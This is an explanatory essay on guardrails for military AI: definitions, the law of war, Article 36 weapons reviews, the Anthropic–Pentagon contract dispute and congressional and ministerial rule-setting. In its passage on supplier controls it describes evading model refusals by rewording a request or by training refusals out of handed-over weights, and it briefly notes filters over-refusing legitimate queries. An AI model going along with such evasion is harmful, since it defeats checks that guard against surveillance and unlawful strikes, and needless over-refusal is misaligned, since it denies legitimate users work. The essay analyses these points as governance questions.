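# Guardrails for military AI: what they should be and how to make them routine practice

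## What a guardrail is and what armed forces use AI for

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that normally need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, predicting when an engine will fail, drafting a staff paper or steering a drone to its target. Guardrails are the limits and requirements that defence ministries, parliaments and sometimes suppliers place on that software. Many governments have published general aims for military AI, but they still disagree with each other, their critics and their contractors about which limits should be binding, who has the authority to set them, and how an organisation with millions of members can apply them every time.

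The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI (it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and in October 2021 NATO agreed six similar principles, listing lawfulness first. Washington's emphasis moved to speed in 2026, starting with a January strategy that made fast adoption the priority. On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December officials had near-term deadlines for setting up the command. Klare (2026), however, in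 *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the June memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security, as a sign of growing caution.

### What counts as a guardrail

A guardrail is a limit or requirement on how people may build, buy or use an AI system. It differs from a principle in that somebody can check whether it has been met. NSPM-11 states a principle when it defines reliability as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". No inspector could fail a unit for missing that aim, because the definition leaves open what is required, which conditions count and who measures. An example of a guardrail is "No unit may use this tool at night until a trial on night imagery shows that it misses fewer than one tank in twenty".

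*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026), a paper on AI agents in business, offers a stricter version of the same test. It rewrites every rule as seven items: who acts, what kind of action it is, what the action applies to, what precondition must hold, what the decision is (allow, deny, escalate, log or rewrite), what evidence remains, and who owns the rule. The rule "AI shall be trustworthy" specifies none of these items.

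Law is harder to separate from guardrails, because some guardrails are laws. But the law of war binds an army whether or not the ministry has written a rule for a particular system, and much of it consists of standards that commanders must use judgement to apply. A guardrail can turn part of a legal duty into something an inspector can check. It can also go further than the law and forbid, as a matter of policy, a use that the law allows. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) separates these layers under three headings: lawfulness, values-based principles, and control measures scaled to the risk, such as testing and post-incident reviews.

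Engineers often use the word more narrowly. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, a guardrail is a component that inspects a system's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks, changes or escalates any that break a policy. Such filters miss some violations. Koch cites a benchmark, WebGuard, on which leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. *AI-GRACE* advises engineers to also enforce important prohibitions by some means that does not depend on the agent's own interpretation. Newer models may well do better on the benchmark, but this advice seems sound at any likely error rate. *The Moral Check* (2026) notes that filters also wrongly refuse a notable share of unusual but legitimate requests, and a military user's questions about blast effects are unusual by civilian standards.

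A filter is therefore one kind of guardrail, and many requirements can never be turned into filters. Koch would automate a rule only if a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and a later review would come too late. Fairness and proportionality don't meet these conditions because they require judgement in context. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), written mainly for clinical research, defines guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries" on what AI does. That is closer to the meaning used here, although an ethical boundary counts only if someone can check it.

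"Guardrail" is also used as a slogan. The privacy group EPIC titled its response to NSPM-11 *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), while the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight". Neither phrase refers to a specific rule. EPIC's accusation does have a factual basis, since Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its guidance. The important questions are which requirements lapsed with that guidance and whether anything has replaced them.

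Guardrails differ in what they do to the person who wants to use a system:

- A prohibition closes off a use however well the system performs. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would rule out AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The text was still a draft.
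- A condition on use permits something within stated bounds of data, place, time, target or user. The Pentagon's office chatbots have clearance for sensitive unclassified data and nothing above it, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports.
- A required procedure obliges people to take a step, such as a review, a trial or a signature. Australia, for instance, has to review the legality of every new weapon under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.
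- A technical control sits in the machine or the network and works whether or not anyone remembers it. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon build in fail-safe mechanisms through which an operator can take manual control.

Real proposals mix these types. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) summarises a bill that would require AI-enabled weapons to have a manual override until their reliability is comparable to that of manned systems, so the technical control would end once the weapon met a condition. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) presents a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill "without human authorization", but this is actually a required procedure, because the weapon may fire with authorisation. The same bill would also bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, and human authorisation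 would not lift that ban. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that some decisions should stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI-enabled decision-making.

### From office chatbots to weapons

Most people in a defence ministry use AI for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to bring commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The portal offered Google's Gemini first and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Staff use them for planning papers, administration and travel forms. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, counted a million users and nearly 40 million prompts during 2026. Officials have since renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, following an order from Trump to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in government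 language. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term does not change existing regulations.

Using AI for desk work also carries risks. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the Pentagon launched a pilot in October 2026 that applies AI to classification, which means deciding who may see which information. A classification mistake could expose an intelligence source or keep a commander from seeing a document they need.

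The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predictive maintenance, planning support and matching people's skills to jobs as uses behind the front line. Armed forces also use AI to analyze imagery, and the best-known system for this is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. GAO, the office that audits federal departments for Congress, describes Maven in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* as software that detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

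The step from analysing images to recommending targets is short. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) distinguish AI that only describes a situation, for example by merging many sensors into one picture, from AI that predicts or recommends what to do, though they concede that a description also influences the commander. A decision support system recommends or ranks options for a person who decides, and Maven has become part of one. Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with target detection already done.

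An autonomous weapon system goes further because, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets without more human action. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09. Hepworth and colleagues call it the most commonly cited one but note that no universal definition exists. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap. Agreement is difficult partly because autonomy comes in degrees. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself and a drone that hunts vehicles over a town for hours both select and engage targets, but few people have the same worries about both.

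AI agents can be used at any point in this range. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans, uses other software and carries out long series of actions with little supervision. Koch worries that each step may look harmless while the whole sequence is unacceptable. CDAO has launched a project called Agent Network with the US Indo-Pacific Command, and it is due to deploy its first "targeting agents" within a year.

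No single rule fits all these uses. Requiring a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it is redundant for a chatbot, because the user who asked for a draft reads it before sending it. On the ship's gun, where there are only seconds to respond, waiting for approval could be fatal. An imagery analyst could formally comply, but someone who has to confirm thousands of detections a day will probably end up approving them without checking. Approving an agent's work step by step can miss exactly the danger that Koch describes. The limit to unclassified data suits the chatbots but would shut down most of Maven.

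Guardrails have to attach to the use case, meaning one AI system employed for one purpose in one setting. One rulebook per product would not be specific enough, because the Pentagon now wants Maven for logistics, force readiness and budgets as well as for strikes. The Pentagon counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026. A few rules do hold everywhere. Under Australian policy, for example, nobody can transfer accountability to a technology in any use of defence AI. Such rules are valuable partly because people can remember them, but they are general principles, and what it takes to follow them depends on the use. Keeping somebody accountable for a strike takes a good deal more than it does for a maintenance forecast, where a name on a work order may be enough.

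### The law, the strike and the life of a system

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever technology the parties use. Three of its rules matter most for military AI. Their standard wording is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of all three rules.

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
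- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precaution: those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if the target proves not to be a military one.

Software can help with these to very different degrees. An image classifier can help determine whether a vehicle carries a missile, because that is a question of fact. Proportionality requires weighing two unlike things against each other, and no sensor can measure whether the expected harm is excessive. Which precautions are feasible depends on the equipment, since a headquarters that gets new images every few minutes can verify more than one that waits hours for them.

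Suppose an army headquarters faces an enemy that moves its missile launchers among ordinary road traffic. Drones and satellites photograph the region, and an AI tool scans the pictures. It scans 10,000 vehicles a day, of which 100 are missile launchers, and nominates possible targets for officers to consider. The tool is a decision support system. It controls no weapon, and people at the headquarters decide what to do about each nomination. The case is invented, but Maven's target detection is a real counterpart.

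US doctrine divides a strike into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding a launcher means noticing a vehicle that might be one, and fixing it means identifying and locating it well enough to act. Tracking keeps it in view while it moves. In the target stage, officers choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and check the law and their orders, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Engagement is the strike itself, and assessment is checking afterwards what it hit. The invented tool is used near the beginning of this chain, while an autonomous weapon can continue through engagement without a person stepping in. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a conference in September 2026 that he wants a "golden thread" of data from sensors through decisions to action. Joining the stages more tightly is likely to leave people less time to question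 an earlier one.

An AI system also has a life cycle. Someone states a requirement, engineers collect data and build the system, and testers try it in realistic conditions, a stage defence documents call test and evaluation. Officials then approve it, units use it and monitor its performance, developers update it, and the force eventually retires it. Different guardrails belong at different stages. A prohibition costs least at the requirement stage, before anyone has spent money. Conditions on use depend on test results. Engineers have to include a manual override in the original design, because adding one later may mean rebuilding the system.

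These stages can be slow or very fast. Stanley said it can take up to 18 months to get from a call for proposals to an authority to operate, the sign-off that lets software run on the department's networks, and wants to shorten that time. Swarm Forge, a CDAO project with US Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. Some stages may also need repeating, because an update can change how an AI system behaves after testers have signed it off. The new version then needs testing again and, for a weapon, perhaps another legal review.

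## Whether existing law is a sufficient limit

One view is that existing law already sets all the limits military AI needs. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, made this official US policy in January in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

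Hegseth presented this as a clarification of responsible AI, but the Pentagon had used that term differently, as the name of its programme for applying the five principles of 2020. The programme's 2022 plan contained 64 lines of effort, according to GAO. The strategy doesn't mention the five principles, but it directs CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026). Anthropic had refused to give up its restrictions, and the Pentagon moved to blacklist it.

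### The argument for "any lawful use"

The position rests on roughly this argument:

1. The law already forbids the serious wrongs that people fear from military AI, such as attacks on civilians and mass surveillance of citizens.
2. The law binds the user whatever the tool. A commander who may not shell a market may not send an autonomous drone to attack it either.
3. Elected governments make the law, and armed forces answer to those governments.
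4. Any further limit is therefore either redundant, because it repeats the law, or illegitimate, because someone without a mandate is overruling the public's representatives.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that the department needed no extra restriction on mass surveillance of Americans because law and Pentagon policy already bar it. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that he also objected to limits set by companies, on the grounds that no single company should control the military's rules. In the June White House memorandum, Trump attributed public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process. Even a critical essay in Tech Policy Press concedes that governments have a duty to protect citizens' rights, while companies answer to shareholders.

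The strongest of these claims, that the law binds users whatever tool they use, is correct and important. Soldiers can go to prison for breaking the law of war, and military lawyers train for years to apply it. A ministry's guideline on trustworthy AI has no comparable penalties or training behind it.

### What the law did not foresee

Surveillance is the clearest case of a serious wrong that the law may not cover. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. The Court extended this reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). But agencies maintain that *Carpenter* applies only when they compel a company to produce records, and they buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Just Security cites a 2020 report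 by the news site Motherboard that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

Such purchases used to matter less because nobody had time to read everything. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* (2026), a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, gives the example of finding every text message in a month that concerns one dissident. A keyword search would miss messages that avoid the dissident's name. A language model can read all the messages, and could also give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. It may be legal to hold each dataset and perform each step, but the result would still be what most people mean by mass surveillance.

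The Pentagon does not count its purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so Michael's assurance is consistent with all of this. The June memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds no protection where the purchase is lawful. People outside the United States have even less protection, because the constitutional limits mostly cover Americans and people on American soil.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and the Senate didn't take it up. This gives some support to the argument that Congress knows about the data market and has made a democratic choice to leave it legal. But the lack of a Senate vote is weak evidence that the public's representatives approve of the practice, let alone of what newer models can do with the data.

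Nobody disputes that the duty of precaution in the law of war applies to targets that software suggests. The difficulty is mostly having enough time to meet that duty. According to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran and to evaluate whether striking them would be legal.

Suppose the headquarters that looks for missile launchers in road traffic has a tool that nominates 300 vehicles a day. If a careful check takes an officer half an hour, checking them all takes 150 hours. Six officers on eight-hour shifts have 48 hours between them, so they can check about a third of the vehicles properly or spend just under ten minutes on each. Striking vehicles that nobody has checked would clearly be unlawful, and striking only the properly checked ones may well be lawful. It is much less clear whether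 striking a vehicle after a ten-minute check would be lawful.

The answer depends on the word "feasible", which many states read as practicable in the circumstances. The commander could argue that the staff had only ten minutes. A critic could answer that the headquarters caused the shortage by letting the tool produce so many names. The critic seems to have the better argument, since slowing the tool down is also feasible, but states have not agreed on what the word requires when software is involved. It might require asking for the tool's error rate or retesting the tool after an update. A rule capping nominations at the number the staff can check would settle the matter for this headquarters without waiting for states to agree.

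There is even less law specific to autonomous weapons. States are still discussing a treaty, and Astral Codex Ten found no US statute specifically about them, only the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. That directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term.

### Who decides what is lawful

Legislators have written little of the law on military AI. An article in Lawfare points out that Congress has required some reports and set up some offices without deciding which applications the military may pursue. The Senate's draft defence bill would change this if it passed. Until then, many of the specific rules are executive policy, which the department that has to follow them can also rewrite. The June memorandum requires an annual review of Directive 3000.09.

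What counts as "lawful" can therefore change during a contract. OpenAI says its agreement binds the Pentagon to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the published wording does this, according to Astral Codex Ten.

The government is also the first to interpret the law. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, observes that it is often the only interpreter at the moment of use, and that a contractor who disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. The government's interpretation may also be secret. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that President George W. Bush could lawfully authorise bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. The public could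 not examine their reasoning, and Justice Department officials with access to it threatened to resign. The government later moved the collection under court supervision, but Congress did not end the bulk collection of phone records until 2015.

Defence ministries can't publish every legal opinion, and judges and legislators with security clearances can read some of them. That reasonably answers the complaint about secrecy, but it makes legality a dependable limit only where someone independent can examine the opinion. Even clear rules need independent scrutiny. According to Just Security, the FBI has repeatedly violated the rules on searching a foreign intelligence database that also contains Americans' emails and calls.

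The final step of the argument, that further limits are redundant or illegitimate, depends on who sets them. The charge of illegitimacy has some force against a company, but none against a legislature or a ministry that restricts its own forces. Armies have long restricted themselves through rules of engagement, which often forbid soldiers to fire where the law of war would let them. Yet Hegseth's strategy also targets the department's own rules, by creating a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute.

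A better reply from supporters of "any lawful use" is that vague extra rules may be worse than settled law. In March 2026, OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement to forbid "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman shows how little this might exclude. If an analyst asks about a foreign network and the answer includes profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental. The published wording does not define domestic surveillance, so each side can believe it got what it wanted. The apparent ban may also make the public less vigilant. According to the think tank CEPA, the government sees a different problem with safeguards inside the model, which it considers so imprecise that they obstruct lawful intelligence work.

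This is a good argument against slogans, and anyone drafting a guardrail should take it seriously. But it doesn't justify leaving everything to the law, because "feasible" and "appropriate" are no more clearly defined than "intentionally", and a cap on nominations is more precise than all three.

### How a legal weapons review works

International law does contain one procedure for catching unlawful tools before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The protocol does not define these terms or prescribe a procedure. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains how the duty applies to AI, and a review on that account goes roughly as follows:

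1. The reviewers decide whether Article 36 covers the tool. A weapon is something that can carry out an attack, together with any part integral to it, such as a missile's targeting sensor. A means of warfare is other equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the general way a force uses either, such as attacking with swarms of drones.
2. They decide whether it is new. Buchan would include an existing tool after a material change. Software that used to defend a network and now pursues intruders into their own systems needs another review, while a drone that engineers have made lighter to save fuel does not.
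3. They gather evidence about how the tool works, including its training, test results and likely effects. The reviewers may be a standing committee, one official or even a commander with a legal adviser, but they need help from engineers.
4. They compare the expected use with all the international law that binds the state, which includes more than the law of war.
5. They approve the tool, reject it or attach conditions. For an AI system, the conditions might be defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable surroundings, or direct human control at all times.

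AI makes the evidence harder to judge. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests even though its developers can't explain how, so reviewers can't be sure it will do as well in a new place. Some systems keep learning after approval. An enemy may also alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan would make technical experts responsible for satisfying the reviewers on these points, and would have the reviewers impose strict conditions or refuse approval if the experts can't.

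Updates also make these reviews difficult in practice. Australia's guide to the reviews extends them across the whole life of an autonomous weapon, while Buchan considers a new review necessary only after a material change. Even the narrower standard could be hard to meet under Hegseth's strategy, which calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. If a new model materially changed how a weapon behaved, reviewers would have less than a month to test the evidence and reach a decision.

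Legal reviews cover weapons much more reliably than decision-support tools. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as a single weapon system, because it goes from spotting a rocket to intercepting it without interruption. Harder cases are Israel's Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures as military targets. Officers make the final decision with both. Buchan argues that both are means of warfare and need a review because they feed directly into targeting, whereas mapping and navigation software does not. This seems right, since a mistake in a target list can kill people just as a fault in a missile can. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it would probably not review the launcher-finding tool, which controls no weapon, even if every strike began with one of the tool's nominations.

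Many states may conduct no weapons reviews. More than 170 are parties to the protocol, but a 2019 count that Buchan cites found fewer than 20 known to carry out reviews. The true number could be higher because states usually keep their reviews secret, which also makes it hard to tell a rigorous review from a formality. The United States and Israel conduct reviews without being parties to the protocol. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it. In principle, then, a US weapons review is a non-statutory requirement of the kind that the Barrier Removal Board may waive.

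Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I and has made firmer commitments. Its Department of Defence policy requires personnel who study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon system to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether it needs an Article 36 review and at which stages. This duty continues throughout the system's life. All other defence AI must also comply with domestic law, the law of war and human rights law. However, the instruction to ask about a review covers only AI "in a weapon system", so staff who buy a separate target-ranking tool could fail to ask whether it needs one, even though Article 36 also covers means of warfare.

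The law requires the launcher headquarters to apply distinction, proportionality and precaution to every strike, but it doesn't specify how many false nominations are tolerable, how long a check should last or what records to keep. A weapons review, if there is one, determines whether the army may lawfully use the tool. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that procurement can shape the tool's design earlier. The army could put a maximum error rate and a logging requirement into the contract before engineers start work. US law specifies even less about commercially bought data, and Congress or the Pentagon would have to write the missing rule.

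## Who may set limits beyond the law: ministries, legislatures or suppliers

Somebody has to write the rules that the law leaves out, such as a cap on how many vehicles the launcher-finding tool may nominate in a day. The defence ministry could write that rule for its own forces, the legislature could impose it, or the company that built the tool could make it a condition of sale. The three differ in how much public mandate they have, how well they know the system, whether they can make a commander comply, and how long their rules last.

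| Who sets the limit | Mandate | Knowledge of the system | Power to enforce | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Indirect, through the elected government | Good on missions and field results, weaker on how a commercial model works inside | Strong, through orders, discipline and budgets | Low: the next minister can rewrite the rule |
| Legislature | Direct | Usually poor, and dependent on what the ministry reports | Strong over money, weak over daily practice | High: repeal takes another vote |
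| Supplier | None, beyond the right to refuse a sale | Best on the model, often poor on the mission | Depends on where the model runs | Low if a rival will sell without the limit |

These tendencies have exceptions. A ministry that trains its own model may know it better than any outside company, and a company with the only adequate model can be very hard to overrule.

### How a supplier can limit a customer

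The most familiar way for an AI company to restrict an army is a usage policy, a list of conditions that every customer accepts. The company can usually revise the policy without the customer's agreement and enforce it by suspending the account. But it has to notice a violation first, and its staff may never see the prompts sent on a classified network.

A contract clause binds one customer on terms that both sides negotiated. It gives the supplier a legal claim, but courts work too slowly for this to help much during a war. Clauses probably work better when they require actions that create a record, such as notifying the supplier of each new use case.

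The company can also train the model, or add a filter, to refuse certain requests. A refusal takes effect at the moment of use, even if nobody is watching. But the model receives only the request, and "rank these trucks by likely cargo" could come from a customs officer or from the launcher headquarters. If the model refused both, customs could not use it for this task, and a determined officer at the headquarters may still get an answer by rewording the question.

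Finally, the company can choose where the model runs. If it runs only on the company's servers, a drone that has lost its data link can't use it to pick a target, and nobody has to define autonomy to enforce that limit. If the company hands over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the customer can run the model anywhere and may be able to train the refusals out of it. This makes the choice of deployment the most powerful of these controls, but also a crude one, because it would also prevent the disconnected drone from using the model to navigate home.

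### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then negotiated over how the department could deploy Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, the position that Hegseth's January strategy made standard for AI contracts.

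The talks failed, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the label, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law in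 question is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and the panel held that it allowed Hegseth to blacklist the company immediately on urgent grounds, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) lists the petition's main arguments: the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and the decision conflicts with precedent and with the San Francisco ruling. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse based the prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court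 reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to extrapolate from. Meanwhile, the designation that the panel upheld remains in place.

The Pentagon's best argument is that it should be free not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, describes this as the central point. Suppose a ship's crew under missile attack switches its gun to automatic, and the supplier of the gun's software believes that this counts as a fully autonomous weapon. No navy can debate that during the attack, or risk the supplier imposing its view through a software update before the next one. Contractors' products carry the same risk, because a targeting program built on Claude would inherit Claude's limits. Even a well-meaning supplier could end up with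 a veto over decisions that voters entrusted to somebody else.

Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something is different from controlling the buyer. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, and it did. Developers also know things about their models that customers don't. A manufacturer that rates a crane for ten tonnes isn't taking over the site manager's authority, and a developer who considers a model too unreliable to fire weapons by itself is in much the same position. The crane comparison doesn't apply to surveillance, where the worry is that the model would work too well. A company that refuses to take part in surveillance is making a moral and political judgement, which it is entitled to make but has no special expertise in.

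Both arguments can be right, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract without designating the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling puts US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This worry seems justified even if Anthropic should not have set the two limits. If the label requires no bad motive, any supplier that wants to write a safety restriction into a contract has to consider the same penalty. The Pentagon could reply that suppliers may still give warnings as long as they don't enforce them. That distinction is fair when a gun is in use, but it is less convincing when a contract is still being negotiated.

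### What the other suppliers accepted

The eight companies that had signed by May accepted the Pentagon's standard of "lawful operational use". OpenAI's contract adds a clause meant to freeze law and policy as they stood at signing and a ban on intentional domestic surveillance. OpenAI's limits mostly restate existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic's two limits would also have applied to lawful uses.

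Restating a policy in a contract can still have some value. If OpenAI's interpretation is correct, the Pentagon would remain bound by the current version of Directive 3000.09 whenever it used OpenAI's models, even if it later loosened the directive. Brad Carson doubts that the published wording achieves this.

Anthropic's refusal seems to have done little directly to limit what the Pentagon does, because the department already has other models. A supplier's limit restrains a military only while every other capable supplier insists on the same limit. The refusal's indirect effect may be larger. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate Armed Services Committee's first attempt to regulate these uses by law.

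### Making every model replaceable

Others conclude from the dispute that a military should be able to replace any model, so that no supplier holds a veto. The U.S. Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on competition in AI procurement and another on including alternative models in the Pentagon's generative AI platform.

The ministry would put each model behind a standard interface, keep the data, instructions and logs itself, and make every candidate model pass the same tests. A unit could then switch models if a supplier withdrew, went bankrupt or shipped a faulty update. This would remove much of the reason for disputes like the one with Anthropic. If the Pentagon could have replaced Claude within a week, it could hardly have argued that relying on Claude endangered operations. It would also have had less to fear from letting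 Anthropic keep its two limits.

The main drawback of replacing a model is losing what people have learned about the old one. Suppose the launcher headquarters replaces one model with another. Each nominates 300 vehicles a day and finds 90 of the 100 launchers, so their test scores are identical. Most of the old model's 210 false alarms were fuel tankers, and over several months the officers learned to look twice at anything that might be a tanker. The new model mistakes livestock trucks for launchers. The officers still scrutinise the tankers but accept the livestock trucks as launchers without a second look, so the headquarters has become more dangerous to civilians even though the measured error rate hasn't changed.

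Testing a new model also takes longer than switching to it. If engineers can swap in a new model in a day but testers need two months to evaluate it, a commander whose supplier has just withdrawn must either do without the tool or use it with an untested model. In wartime many would use the untested model. The obvious remedy is to keep a second model tested and the staff trained on it, at close to double the cost. That may be worth paying for a targeting tool, but it would be a waste for software that fills in travel forms, where almost any model will do.

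A supplier that expects to be replaced also has less reason to study the customer's mission or volunteer bad news, particularly if a rival keeps quiet about the same weakness. Ministries could offset this by making disclosure of known failures a condition of every contract. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The reporting requirements matter more, because voluntary guidance probably won't get a company to reveal weaknesses that could lose it a contract.

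Replaceability deals only with the supplier's veto. Somebody in government still has to decide what the replacement model may do.

### Rules by directive

A defence ministry can set limits fastest, because a directive is an internal order that needs the secretary's or deputy secretary's signature but no vote. If units discover that the launcher-finding tool fails in snow, the ministry can forbid its use in snow everywhere within days, and lift the ban as soon as a better version passes its tests. No legislature could change rules that quickly, and most wouldn't want to. The ministry also sees classified test results and knows how units work in practice.

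A directive is just as easy to withdraw. In June, the advocacy group ARI wrote to the armed services committees of both chambers that Directive 3000.09 "can be rewritten anytime, with no vote in Congress". ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) concludes that such a directive isn't enough for decisions about life and death. The White House illustrated the point the same month when it ordered an update of the directive. Speed is useful when an official needs to correct a mistake, but the same procedure lets an official remove a limit just because it has become inconvenient.

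A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would keep some of the speed. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles and its 2022 implementation plan "as in effect on January 1, 2025". The Pentagon could still revise both documents, but it would have to publish any revision at least 30 days before it took effect, and the older versions would remain the legal minimum for these weapons. Publishing revisions would take little effort, and the Pentagon couldn't withdraw the principles quietly. General principles for AI can be published a month in advance, but the same requirement wouldn't suit rules of engagement, which often have to stay secret.

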